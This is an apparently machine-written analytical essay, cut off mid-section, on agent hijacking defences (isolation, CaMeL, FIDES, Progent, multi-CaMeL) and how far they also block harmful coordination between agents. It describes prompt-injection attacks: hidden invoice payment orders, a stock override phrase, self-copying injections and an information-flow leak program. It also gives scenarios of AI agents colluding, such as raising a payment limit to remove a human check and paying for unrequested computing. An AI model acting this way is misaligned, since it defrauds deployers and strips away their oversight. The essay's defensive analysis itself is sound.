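# How far defences against AI agent hijacking also prevent harmful coordination between agents

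## Agent hijacking, isolation and the argument from deployers' self-interest

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by using tools, for example to read and send email, run code, search files or pay bills. Deployers, the organisations that use agents (as distinct from the developers that train the models), face two dangers. An outsider can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, and several agents can act together towards a result that nobody responsible for them wants. Security engineers have worked mostly on hijacking, and one of their main defences is isolation, which means limiting what each agent can read, do and reach. Isolation can also make it harder for agents to coordinate, so firms that only mean to protect their own money may also prevent a good deal of harmful coordination. Whether they do depends on how hijacking works, what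 firms isolate and how long they keep the limits in place.

### How text takes over an agent

An agent works in a loop, which *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks into six steps, two of them optional. The model receives standing instructions from the agent's developer and a request from the user. It may fetch documents from a database, and it may reason in writing about what to do next. It then produces a tool call, which names a tool and the settings to run it with. The surrounding software runs the tool, and the result goes back into the model's context, the text it uses to work out its next step. Then the loop starts again.

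The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the body of a stranger's email as a single text, with markers between them, and nothing enforces the difference in authority. In a prompt injection, someone exploits this by planting instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview, and the model may well do so.

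Security engineers had seen a similar problem with SQL, the language in which programs send commands to databases. Many websites used to build those commands by pasting a visitor's input straight into them, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL where the form asked for a surname could make the database return its contents. The solution was the parameterised query. The program fixes the command in advance with a blank in it, and the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a value for the blank, never as part of the command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups prompt injection with SQL injection, buffer overflows and cross-site scripting, because in all of them a single channel carries both control and data. Where engineers have solved one of these problems, they did it by changing the structure,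 not by getting better at spotting malicious input.

The comparison with SQL injection helps explain the problem but is a poor guide to fixing it. A database has a parser that can tell a command from a value, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from a sequence of them, so it has no separate place for the text of an email. Developers can train a model to favour its user's instructions, or mark the email as data, and both help somewhat. But the model still has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix this the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. On this view a model is an "inherently confusable deputy": someone who lacks its powers can persuade it to use them.

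A further difficulty, which the comparison with SQL partly hides, is that a good agent often ought to act on what it reads. Wang and colleagues point to agents that must follow a configuration file, or do one thing if a document says X and another if it says Y. An agent that handles invoices has to take the amount from the invoice. A rule that nothing in an email may influence the agent's actions would be safe but would make the agent useless for this job.

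Defences that work on or inside the model have performed poorly. Narisetty and colleagues describe a test of twelve published defences, most of which had first reported attack success near zero. Attackers who knew the defence and adapted to it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Narisetty and colleagues also report that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Someone attacking by email can easily make a hundred attempts. Those figures are a year old and newer models may do better, but hijacking was clearly still a problem in July 2026. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days that month.

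### Four agents and one email

Suppose a firm runs four agents. An email agent reads incoming mail, answers routine questions and passes on anything that needs action. A payments agent can send money from the firm's account. A coding agent maintains the firm's internal software. An orchestrator (an agent or program that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents) takes requests from staff and the email agent.

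An invoice arrives by email from what looks like a regular supplier. Below the visible text, a message in white letters on a white background tells any AI assistant that the supplier has changed banks, that the finance director has approved payment, and that €40,000 must go to the new account today. The email agent reads the whole email and passes on a task to pay the invoice, with the new account details attached, marked as approved and urgent. The orchestrator assigns the task to the payments agent, which pays. The payments agent never saw the email, only an ordinary instruction from the orchestrator of the kind it receives fifty times a day.

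Attackers are already hiding payment instructions for AI systems in emails and websites. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found a hidden block in an invoice email that told the summarising AI to add a fake priority action changing a vendor's payment details. In October 2026 another company, Sublime Security, saw a campaign with invoices of about $88,000, addressed mostly to financial controllers. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes how the senders hid their instructions in white text one pixel high, encoded in characters that do not show on a screen. In the Barracuda case, the attackers still had to fool an employee into making the transfer. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes websites with hidden text intended to make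 agents send cryptocurrency payments themselves, without an employee's involvement. The firm with four agents is exposed to the same kind of attack.

### Isolation, coordination and collusion

Isolation means enforced limits on what an agent can read, do and reach, including which other agents it can reach. If the firm writes into the email agent's instructions that it must never pass on payment orders, nothing enforces that rule. The rule is only more text in the context, and the model may follow the planted order instead. Pogorelec (2026), in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and SANS, a security training organisation, regard such instructions as suggestions. They recommend default-deny, in which a system refuses anything that no rule expressly allows.

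The firm could, for example, block every route from the email agent to the payments agent, including any through the orchestrator. It could let the payments agent pay only accounts on a list that a human keeps. It could run the coding agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. More elaborate designs split the work between two models, one that plans and never reads untrusted text and one that reads it but cannot act.

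David C cites a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger may not order payments from a firm, so the firm's agent may not order them while reading a stranger's email. Applied consistently, the rule also governs links between agents, because if the email agent can send tasks to the payments agent, then in effect so can anyone who knows the firm's email address.

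The other danger is harmful coordination, in which several agents act together towards a result that the people responsible for them do not want. It is called collusion when the agents knowingly act together, openly or in secret. Anti-coordination safeguards are meant to stop agents from forming a group that acts against human wishes. Examples include blocking messages between the coding agent and the payments agent, or monitoring everything the four agents write to one another. Testing each agent alone is not enough, because individually safe agents can form an unsafe system when combined (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*).

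The same firm can be harmed on a day when no attacker writes to it. The payments agent has a long queue, because a script holds every payment above €50,000 until a human has reviewed it. The payments agent asks the coding agent, which maintains the script, to raise the limit to €100,000. The coding agent does so, and in return asks the payments agent to pay a bill for extra computing capacity that nobody at the firm ordered. Both agents have used only permissions they already had. The firm no longer has a human check on payments between €50,000 and €100,000, and it has paid for capacity it did not want.

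Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, turn this idea into a quantity that an auditor can measure. They study groups of agents with a common task, and write F(x) for the score that the intended objective gives to a combination x of all the agents' choices. A coalition of two or more agents is Δ-collusive if

F(x\*) − F(x′) ≥ Δ, with Δ > 0,

where x\* is the combination the agents produce in normal operation, and x′ is the one that results when the coalition makes its own choices and everyone else carries on as before. If the firm's objective counts each euro spent without proper authority as a loss of one, the unwanted computing bill lowers F by its full amount.

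The inequality measures damage, whatever its source. An email agent and a payments agent that between them send €40,000 to a fraudster also lower F, though nobody would call that collusion. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues distinguish such cases by the source of intent, which may lie with a human outside the system, emerge within the agents, or be a mixture of both. They note that the observable damage can be the same in each case, but that the distinction matters because it determines where to intervene. Deleting the planted email would prevent the €40,000 payment, whereas the case of the raised limit involves no such email. The agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 belong with the raised-limit case. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that they took "dangerous actions that no human directed".

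Some cases involve both hijacking and coordination. An attacker's email could tell the email agent to recruit the coding agent, and the two could then work out the details themselves. Nakamura and colleagues make a related distinction between prompted collusion, where the experimenters give agents a secret side goal, and unprompted collusion, where agents behave as though they had such a goal even though nobody gave them one. They tested nineteen models by giving two agents a secret channel, and report that most models showed some propensity to collude unprompted. The sample message they print is mild, with one agent telling another which chore it is taking and suggesting that they avoid duplicating work.

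### The argument in four premises

The argument from deployers' self-interest goes like this:

1. Deployers lose enough from hijacking to isolate their agents for their own reasons.
2. The isolation they adopt cuts links between agents, and not only links to outside text.
3. Harmful coordination needs those links.
4. Deployers will keep the isolation as agents become more able, and more useful when connected.

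Deployers therefore provide much of the protection against harmful coordination even if no law requires it and none of them worries about collusion. The protection also works without anyone having to find out what the agents intend. If the coding agent has no link to the payments agent, the two can't make the deal over the payment limit, whether or not they would otherwise have made it.

"Much" is a matter of degree, and so is each of the four premises: how many deployers isolate their agents, how many of the links between agents they cut, how much harmful coordination depends on those links, and how long all this lasts. The shortfalls multiply, so if each premise held for four-fifths of the cases left by the earlier premises, the protection would cover about two-fifths of all cases.

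Premise 1 would be false if losses from hijacking were small compared with the cost of isolation, or if they fell mostly on someone else, such as a customer whose records leaked. It would also be false if deployers had a cheaper way to avoid the loss. Barracuda's advice, in Mascellino's account, includes human approval for payments and for changes to vendor details. A firm that adopts only that advice has probably saved its €40,000, but its four agents can still talk to one another as freely as before. The premise could also become true late. With SQL injection, better defaults followed a decade of compromises. The risk was known in the 1990s, but by David C's account attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL had become a core part of many websites and few of them had dealt with the risk.

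Premise 2 depends on which sources firms isolate their agents from. The threat model that Narisetty and colleagues describe as standard treats other agents' earlier outputs as untrusted, along with emails and web pages, so a firm that follows it to the letter will separate its agents from one another. The premise would be false if most firms guarded only against emails and web pages and treated whatever came from their own agents as safe. It would also be false if they relied on a gate in front of consequential actions. A gate that compares each payment with a list of approved accounts stops a planted payment order but does not restrict messages between agents. Firms can also easily leave links between agents in place by oversight. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a single configuration line listing a shared message board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it.

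Only premise 3 is about the agents themselves. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues define a multi-agent system so that its members may interact by communicating directly or by changing a shared environment. If changing the environment is enough for collusion, blocking direct communication will not prevent it. For example, the coding agent could leave a comment in a file that the payments agent later opens. The premise would also fail if agents could hide messages inside traffic the firm permits. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "secret collusion" for covert coordination that does not show in the transcripts of what agents write to one another. The premise would fail, too, if agents needed no messages, for instance because four copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. Even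 a strict firm has to keep some links between agents. Four agents have six possible links, and if all work goes through the orchestrator, three remain and any two agents are still at most two steps apart.

Premise 4 depends on a comparison that the firm will repeat every year. Suppose a link between two agents is worth V a year to the firm and raises the yearly probability of a hijack costing the firm L by p. The firm gains by leaving the link cut as long as pL is greater than V. L includes only the firm's own losses, so the comparison leaves out anything connected agents might do to people outside the firm at no cost to the firm.

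The premise would be false if V overtook pL, which could happen because V rises or p falls. V is already above zero. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found none that combined high trustworthiness, high usefulness and low delay. They measured costs of up to three times the baseline for defences that police an agent's actions. V may grow as agents improve, because there may be more work that a connected group could do and a divided one could not. It could grow enormously if, as some researchers suppose, general intelligence could emerge from many connected agents before any single model has it. p may fall if developers make models much harder to hijack. The firm would then have less reason to keep the email agent away from the payments agent, and it could sensibly reconnect them without having learnt anything about whether its agents would collude.

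## Dual-model designs and data that carries permissions

If a single agent both reads strangers' email and pays bills, a firm can't protect it by cutting a link between agents. Three designs published between 2023 and 2025 instead put a barrier inside the agent, between the part that reads outside text and the part that chooses actions. All three enforce it with ordinary software, because their designers expect a model to sometimes obey planted instructions, however well it is trained.

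### Why defences inside the model failed

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke the twelve published defences, and argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that these had looked sound because of how their developers tested them. The developers had either reused a fixed list of attack texts from earlier work or run a generic search program with little computation, and neither method was adapted to the defence being tested. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack to suit each defence and refined it by trial and error. A program or a person wrote a candidate text, saw how the defended model responded, and revised it.

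Two of the twelve defences were spotlighting, which puts special markers around outside text, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after that text to keep the model on task. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks with planted attacks. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. In one successful attack, the planted text stated that an access policy required the agent to invite a new user to the workspace before continuing with the user's request. Repeating the request doesn't prevent this kind of attack, because the planted steps are presented as part of the request.

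More recent models still have the problem. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that defending models resisted less often as the attacking model got stronger. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the strongest attacker. So a developer can lower the rate of hijacking, but has no good grounds to promise that it will stay as low against next year's attackers.

### A planner that never reads the email

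Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model, the planner, takes the user's requests and can call tools. A quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools, and the design assumes that it could start acting against the user at any time. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them. It runs the tools, stores each piece of outside text under a name such as `$VAR1`, and shows the planner only the name.

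Suppose for now that one agent does all the work of the firm's four, and that the invoice with the hidden payment order is in its inbox. An employee requests a summary of the latest email. The planner has the controller fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`, then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The quarantined model reads the whole email, including the white text, and the controller stores its output as `$VAR2` and displays it on the planner's instruction. Even if the planted order hijacks the quarantined model, that model cannot make payments, and the planner receives only the two variable names, so the €40,000 stays in the account. The employee may still read a summary that urges an immediate payment, and Willison concedes that the design does little against that kind of trickery.

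Now suppose the employee asks the agent to pay the invoice. The planner has the email fetched, has the quarantined model extract the account number and the amount, and calls the payment tool with `$VAR2` and `$VAR3`. The email says the supplier has changed banks, so `$VAR2` holds the fraudster's account number. The controller fills in the values and the payment goes to the fraudster. The planner carried out the employee's request with the right tool and in the right order, and the attacker only had to supply a value.

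Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a milder version of the same gap in agents that fix their plan before reading anything. If the user asks such an agent to send today's schedule to John Doe, text planted in the calendar can corrupt the message body but cannot change the recipient, because the user supplied the address. In the invoice case, the agent also has to find the recipient, and the email is the easiest place to get it.

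### Labels that say where a value came from

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, closes this gap, and Willison credits it with fixing a flaw in his own design. The planner turns the user's request into a short program before the agent reads any outside text. For the invoice it might write:

```
email = get_email("supplier invoice, today")
account, amount = quarantined_model(email, "account number and amount due")
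pay(account, amount)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and attaches a capability label to every value. The label records where the value came from and who may receive it, and a value computed from other values inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the deployer's policy. Suppose the firm's policy lets `pay` accept an account number only from the firm's own supplier register or from an employee. The label on `account` shows that it came from an outside email, so the interpreter blocks the call or asks the employee to approve it. If the planner had looked up the account in the register, the payment would have gone to the real supplier.

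The amount is harder to verify because the invoice is the proper source for it. If the policy lets amounts come from invoices, a false amount from the right supplier will pass. The label shows only where the amount came from, so somebody has to check whether it is correct against an order or a contract.

Without labels on values, permission to use a tool gives only coarse control over what an agent does with it. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes an agent running on an operating-system kernel that refuses any function the user's task does not need. The kernel stopped 233 (65%) of the 358 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The rest used only functions the task needed, and about half of them sent money to the attacker. The task needed the payment function to pay a bill, and permission to use that function does not restrict who receives the money.

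### Integrity rules and the whole run

The reasoning behind these labels is much older than language models. Narisetty and colleagues trace it to a model of integrity that Kenneth Biba set out in 1977. Give every agent and every piece of data a level of trustworthiness, and write *i*(*s*) for the level of the agent, *i*(*d*) for that of the data it reads, and *i*(*o*) for that of the thing it wants to change. In the version that suits AI agents, two rules apply:

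1. **Simple integrity.** An agent that reads less trustworthy data sinks to the level of that data: after reading, *i*(*s*) becomes min(*i*(*s*), *i*(*d*)).
2. **Star integrity, or "no write up".** An agent may change something only if *i*(*o*) ≤ *i*(*s*).

Suppose the stranger's email has level 0 and the firm's bank account has level 1. The agent starts at level 1 and drops to 0 when it reads the email, under the simple integrity rule. If it then tries to make a payment, the "no write up" rule blocks it, because paying would change the level-1 account. Both rules are needed, because the simple integrity rule only lowers the agent's level, and without that drop the "no write up" rule would allow the payment. The agent can return to level 1 only if a trusted party, such as an employee, vouches for what it has read.

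*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that applies rules of this kind to every message, tool call and result in a run. Each item has an integrity label, trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, which can be the set of people allowed to read it. Anything derived from several items inherits the restrictions of all of them, so a text that combines trusted and untrusted material is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cem may read one document and Ben, Cem and Dana another, only Ben and Cem may read a summary of both.

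Costa and colleagues enforce two policies before a tool call. The first allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it and the arguments that matter are trusted. The second, a confidentiality policy, lets data leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The confidentiality policy does not stop the planted payment, but it would have limited the damage if the email had asked for the firm's payroll.

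Unlike CaMeL, FIDES does not need a complete plan in advance. The planner works in the ordinary loop and decides what to do after each result. When the untrusted email arrives, FIDES hides it behind a variable name so that the planner's own context stays trusted, and the planner has three ways to go on:

- It can pass the hidden account number straight to the payment tool. The decision to pay is trusted but the account number is not, so the policy blocks the call.
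- It can open the variable and read the email. Its whole context then becomes untrusted, and so does every payment it proposes afterwards.
- It can ask a quarantined model a question with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the email is a request for payment from a supplier. FIDES records that the answer is untrusted but can only be yes or no, and the deployer may decide that one bit is too little to carry an attack.

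If the deployer allows the yes-or-no answer, the planner can pay the amount on file to the account on file. The attacker then influences only whether that payment happens today.

### What the labels cost

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's main result was that, with OpenAI's o3 model, it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task.

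In later tests, few or no attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but estimates of how much it reduces task completion vary widely. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of banking tasks it completed. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that none of the original AgentDojo attacks it selected worked on a recent model, even without a defence. On newly written attacks, 17.5% succeeded against the undefended agent and 2.5% against CaMeL, which completed 27.5% of the tasks.

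Much of the spread probably comes from which model does the planning, how strict the policies are and how many tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. A CaMeL planner has to write code to handle results it has not seen. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL lowered success on industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. They ran it without any policies, so these figures reflect only the effect of separating the planner from the reader. Benchmarks may also overstate how well such designs perform. As Wang and colleagues point out, most benchmark tasks are fully specified in the user's request. An agent that ignores everything else it reads does well on those tasks.

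Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that task success is the wrong yardstick, or at least an unfair one. In practice, they say, deployers do not let undefended agents act freely. They make a human approve each consequential action, and labels can remove the need for many of those approvals. Let *v*(τ) be the number of tool calls in a run τ that the policy would not allow without a human's approval. Kolluri and colleagues then define

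TCR@*k* = the share of all tasks that the agent completes with *v*(τ) ≤ *k*,

where TCR stands for task completion rate. They also add up *v*(τ) over all completed tasks to get the load on the humans. Earlier papers had compared TCR@0 for the defended agent with TCR@∞ for the undefended one. In other words, the defended agent had to manage alone, while the undefended one had in effect received every approval it might need.

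Labels look much better when agents with and without them are compared on the same footing. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, a basic agent that needs approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without human help. The same agent with labels completed 35.5%, and FIDES completed 50.1%. Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the planner what the labels and policies are, completed 59.1%. The number of approvals over all completed tasks fell from 48.2 for the basic agent to 18.8 for FIDES. Prudentia can also ask a human to vouch for a document once, where other agents would ask about every action that follows from it, so a ten-item to-do list needs one question instead of ten.

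This is a fair point about firms that require approvals. Firms that already let their agents pay bills unattended have no approvals to save, and labels still reduce the number of tasks their agents complete. The measure also depends on the approver paying attention. If users click "OK" on everything as fast as possible, as Willison expected, the count understates the value of a defence that rarely needs approval, because people may actually read a rare request.

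### How enforcement outside the model has held up

Narisetty and colleagues complained in June 2026 that developers had tested label and permission systems mostly with fixed lists of attacks, a method that had given misleading results for earlier defences. They ran a small test using an attack designed for a specific defence, Progent, which limits tool calls by written rules. On a weak open model, Progent cut the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the attack designed for Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They acknowledge that this lower rate may be due as much to their attack as to the defence. Disguising the malicious step as routine may have made the agent less likely to carry it out.

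Attacks that stay inside the user's task are more revealing. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built 90 cases in which the attacker only changes a detail of an action the task already requires, such as the size of a refund. Averaged over five models, these attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time with no defence and 15.4% with Progent, which made little difference because a forged refund uses the same tool as a real one. CaMeL reduced the rate to 1.3%, but with no attack it completed only 13.3% of the tasks, compared with 95.3% for the undefended agent. Many of these tasks depend on values that the agent finds while working, and a strict rule about where values come from also blocks many legitimate ones.

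A less restrictive version of the same idea may be possible. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a monitor that lets a sensitive argument through whenever trusted context supports it. On AgentDojo, it cut the attack success rate from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4, and the agents completed about as many tasks under attack as before. The attacks that still worked with GPT-4o targeted only what the agent wrote to its user, changed an argument that no policy covered, or came in through an unlabelled field. The last two are setup mistakes, and a firm with hundreds of tools will make some.

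The approach also seems to need well-defined tool calls. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that adapting CaMeL and Progent to a coding agent did not measurably improve security. That agent types free-form commands into a shell, where a single line can read a file, transform it and send it somewhere. The result covers only these adaptations, but the firm's coding agent probably works much like the one tested.

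Labels have done far better than training or filtering against the attacks researchers have tried. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody in these tests attacked a label system nearly as hard as Nasr and colleagues attacked the twelve earlier defences.

### What the labels miss

A label follows data from one variable to the next. Information can also travel in the choice of what to do, and CaMeL's interpreter catches only part of that. Garby and colleagues adapt a classic example, in which a program is supposed to keep an account balance secret. In outline it goes like this:

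```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email("m@evil.com", "rich!")
```

Suppose the balance is above the threshold. The third line sets `tmp` to False and labels it secret, because the assignment depends on a secret condition. The fourth line then does nothing, so `rich` stays True and keeps its public label, and the last line sends the email. If the balance is below the threshold, the fourth line sets `rich` to False and no email is sent. The attacker learns the secret from whether the email arrives, but the interpreter doesn't detect a secret value reaching the email tool in either case. It updates a variable's label only when an assignment runs, and here the skipped assignment to `rich` reveals the secret.

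Garby and colleagues found another leak just outside the interpreter. When a policy blocks a run, CaMeL's surrounding software tries again, and whether the policy blocked the run can depend on a secret. Leaking one bit this way is fairly harmless, but a loop that keeps retrying can leak the whole secret bit by bit.

FIDES deliberately leaves this kind of flow open. Costa and colleagues guarantee only that secret data does not flow directly to someone who may not read it, and accept that an observer who sees the sequence of tool calls may infer a little about that data. A complete guarantee would in practice forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret, and few useful agents could work under that rule. Permitted outputs can also leak secrets. *DelegateGuard* (2026) includes a proof that if a permission system allows an output that an outsider can see, then for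 any secret there is a run in which that output carries the secret and the system lets it pass. Preventing this requires inspecting the content as well as the permission.

Several papers from 2026 propose precise definitions of a secure agent. Garby and colleagues use a form of noninterference, which requires that changing inputs an observer should not be able to detect leaves the probabilities of everything the observer sees unchanged, except for whether the run finishes. They give a computer-checked proof that every program in their small agent language has this property. An agent they wrote in this language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does with its policy checks off.

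In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) finds noninterference too strict, because a calendar assistant that tells people when its owner is free would count as insecure. Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys outside text. The agent is secure if planted text reveals only what an attacker could also have learned from the twin. By this definition, an email that tricks the assistant into sending the calendar is harmless, because an honest meeting request would have produced the same reply, but an email that extracts a password-reset code is a breach. Dongol also proves that an agent is secure in this sense if, as soon as it reads planted text, it permanently loses every tool that such text could call. The proof assumes, among other things, that each planted instruction triggers a single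 call.

By this definition the stolen €40,000 is not a breach, because the payment reveals no secret. Dongol explicitly excludes attacks that make an agent act without leaking anything, as well as systems of several agents. Zhang and colleagues' definition does cover the theft, because it counts any text as an injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority over. If the firm's register is supposed to determine where the money goes, a sentence in an invoice that states a new account number is an injection, even if it doesn't order anyone to do anything.

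### Two agents, each with its own labels

Most of this work protects a single agent, and the protection can fail when that agent communicates with another. Suppose each of the firm's four agents has its own copy of CaMeL. The email agent's planner never reads the invoice, and returns a task description to the orchestrator as a labelled value. The orchestrator's planner never reads the description either, and writes a program that pastes it into a request to the payments agent. But the payments agent treats anything the orchestrator sends as a trusted instruction from its user, so its planner reads the planted order in full and writes a program that pays the fraudster.

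Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and produced it with three agents running GPT-5.2. A user asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, and the applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator and the database agent wrote the same programs they would have written without the attack, but the notification agent's program had an extra line that sent the email.

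They also show that the problem arises in any system of two or more agents arranged as a tree, where each agent takes orders from the one above it and at least one tool returns untrusted data. If the agent with that tool has an agent below it, some request will lead it to put the untrusted data into an instruction to that agent. If it has an agent above it, that agent can receive the data and send it back down as a new instruction. Either way, the untrusted data ends up steering a planner, even though each agent is secure on its own. In a version of AgentDojo with several agents, however, attacks succeeded only 0.2% of the time when each agent had a separate CaMeL, compared with 12.9% without CaMeL. Attackers who wrote their texts with the boundary in mind might do better.

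The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each link between agents two channels. One carries instructions, which the receiving planner reads, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data with its labels attached, and the receiving planner can pass this data around but not read it. With this change, no attack in the benchmark succeeded, and task success on the maintenance tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

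Peters-Gill and colleagues designed the rule to guard against planted text, but it would also hinder the bargain over the payment limit. Multi-CaMeL treats an agent's reply as tool output. When the payments agent asks for a higher limit, its request reaches the orchestrator as data that the orchestrator's planner does not read and may not turn into an instruction. The coding agent can receive at most a sealed variable, which its planner does not read either. The two planners therefore cannot negotiate in words, whether or not an attacker is involved.

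Agents could still coordinate in several ways. Instructions still flow downwards in plain language, so an orchestrator could order the limit raised, and all of these designs assume the planner is trustworthy. An agent lower down can also steer the others to a limited extent, because its reply can determine which of several prepared branches the orchestrator's program takes. The guarantee covers only agents arranged in a tree. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave agents that message one another as equals, or that work through a shared queue or memory, to future research.

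Whether FIDES prevents harmful coordination depends on how the operator labels messages. Its planner can read another agent's message in full, but if the message is labelled untrusted, the planner can't take consequential actions afterwards. A firm worried about fraudulent invoices has an obvious reason to label email from strangers as untrusted, but much less reason to do the same for messages from its own coding agent. If it labels those messages as trusted, the payments agent can read them and act on them as freely as before.

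## Separate identities, permissions and sandboxes for each agent

A firm has good reason to distrust messages from its own coding agent, because an attacker may have hijacked it. A planted instruction can include an order to pass the instruction on, so every agent that obeys becomes a new sender. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) describes such attacks as spreading through "the same inter-agent trust boundaries that enable legitimate coordination". If firms isolate their agents from one another as well as from outsiders, they will probably do so to stop this spread.

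### Injections that copy themselves

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) ran an early experiment with a chain of agents, each working on the previous one's output. The first agent read an email, PDF or web page containing planted text. This text had four parts: an order to ignore earlier instructions, tasks for particular kinds of agent, a space for collecting data, and an order to copy the whole text into the agent's output. In the data-theft version, the document reader passed the text to a database agent, which added confidential records to the data space, and a coding agent then sent the records to the attacker.

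Lee and Tiwari compared this text with one that lacked the instruction to copy itself, using 360 combinations of user request and attack for scams, malware and false content. When every agent could see the full message history, self-copying raised the success rate by 13.92% with GPT-4o and roughly tripled it with GPT-3.5 Turbo. When each agent saw only part of the history, self-copying attacks succeeded about 20% less often, and attacks without copying often failed to get past the second agent. Limiting how much agents saw of one another's messages therefore helped, but only moderately against self-copying text.

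They also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, with one agent infected at the start. The infection reached everyone in the smallest town after 4.7 turns on average and everyone in the largest after about 11. It died out unless the infecting text also manipulated the score that determined which memories an agent recalled.

Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same weakness. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the problem on 25 September 2026, after its automated attack-finding system had produced self-replicating injections in simulated environments. *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026) describes the simplest case. A user asks an agent to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant and book a session. Hidden text in the email tells the agent to reply only in Spanish and to quote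 the whole email at the end, supposedly so that a scheduling system can index it. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.4-mini, did both, so its reply carried the same instructions to the next reader. A longer attack worked on the larger GPT-5.5, leading it through several plausible steps in Slack before it forwarded the planted message.

OpenAI has seen no such attacks outside its training environments, and it now trains its models to resist them. If the training works, the extra risk of a hijack from each link (*p*) will fall, and the firm will have less reason to cut the link.

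*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of cutting links more directly. The researchers put six coding agents on a shared software project and gave one of them a system prompt (its standing instructions) containing a belief and a drive to spread it by private message. The beliefs ranged from concern for whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. An agent counted as having adopted the belief if its memory file ended up clearly advocating it. Far fewer agents adopted the belief when the first agent could message only one other, which could then message the rest, than when it could message all five. The method may explain part of the difference, because the researchers had bred their most contagious prompts in the fully connected group.

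In the same experiments, a short warning about such ideas in each agent's system prompt made the agents almost completely immune to them. A firm that trusted this result could add the warning and leave all its links in place, and premise 2 would then fail for that firm.

### Limits on what each agent may do

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published design principles for protecting information in computers, and two are central here. Least privilege means giving each program only the permissions its job needs. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, even when the program has passed the same check before.

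Progent, a system that Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, introduced, applies both principles to agents. It sits between an agent and its tools and compares every tool call with a list of rules. For the payments agent, the list might look like this:

```
allow read_invoice  when status == "approved"
allow pay           when account in supplier_register
                     and amount <= 50000
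```

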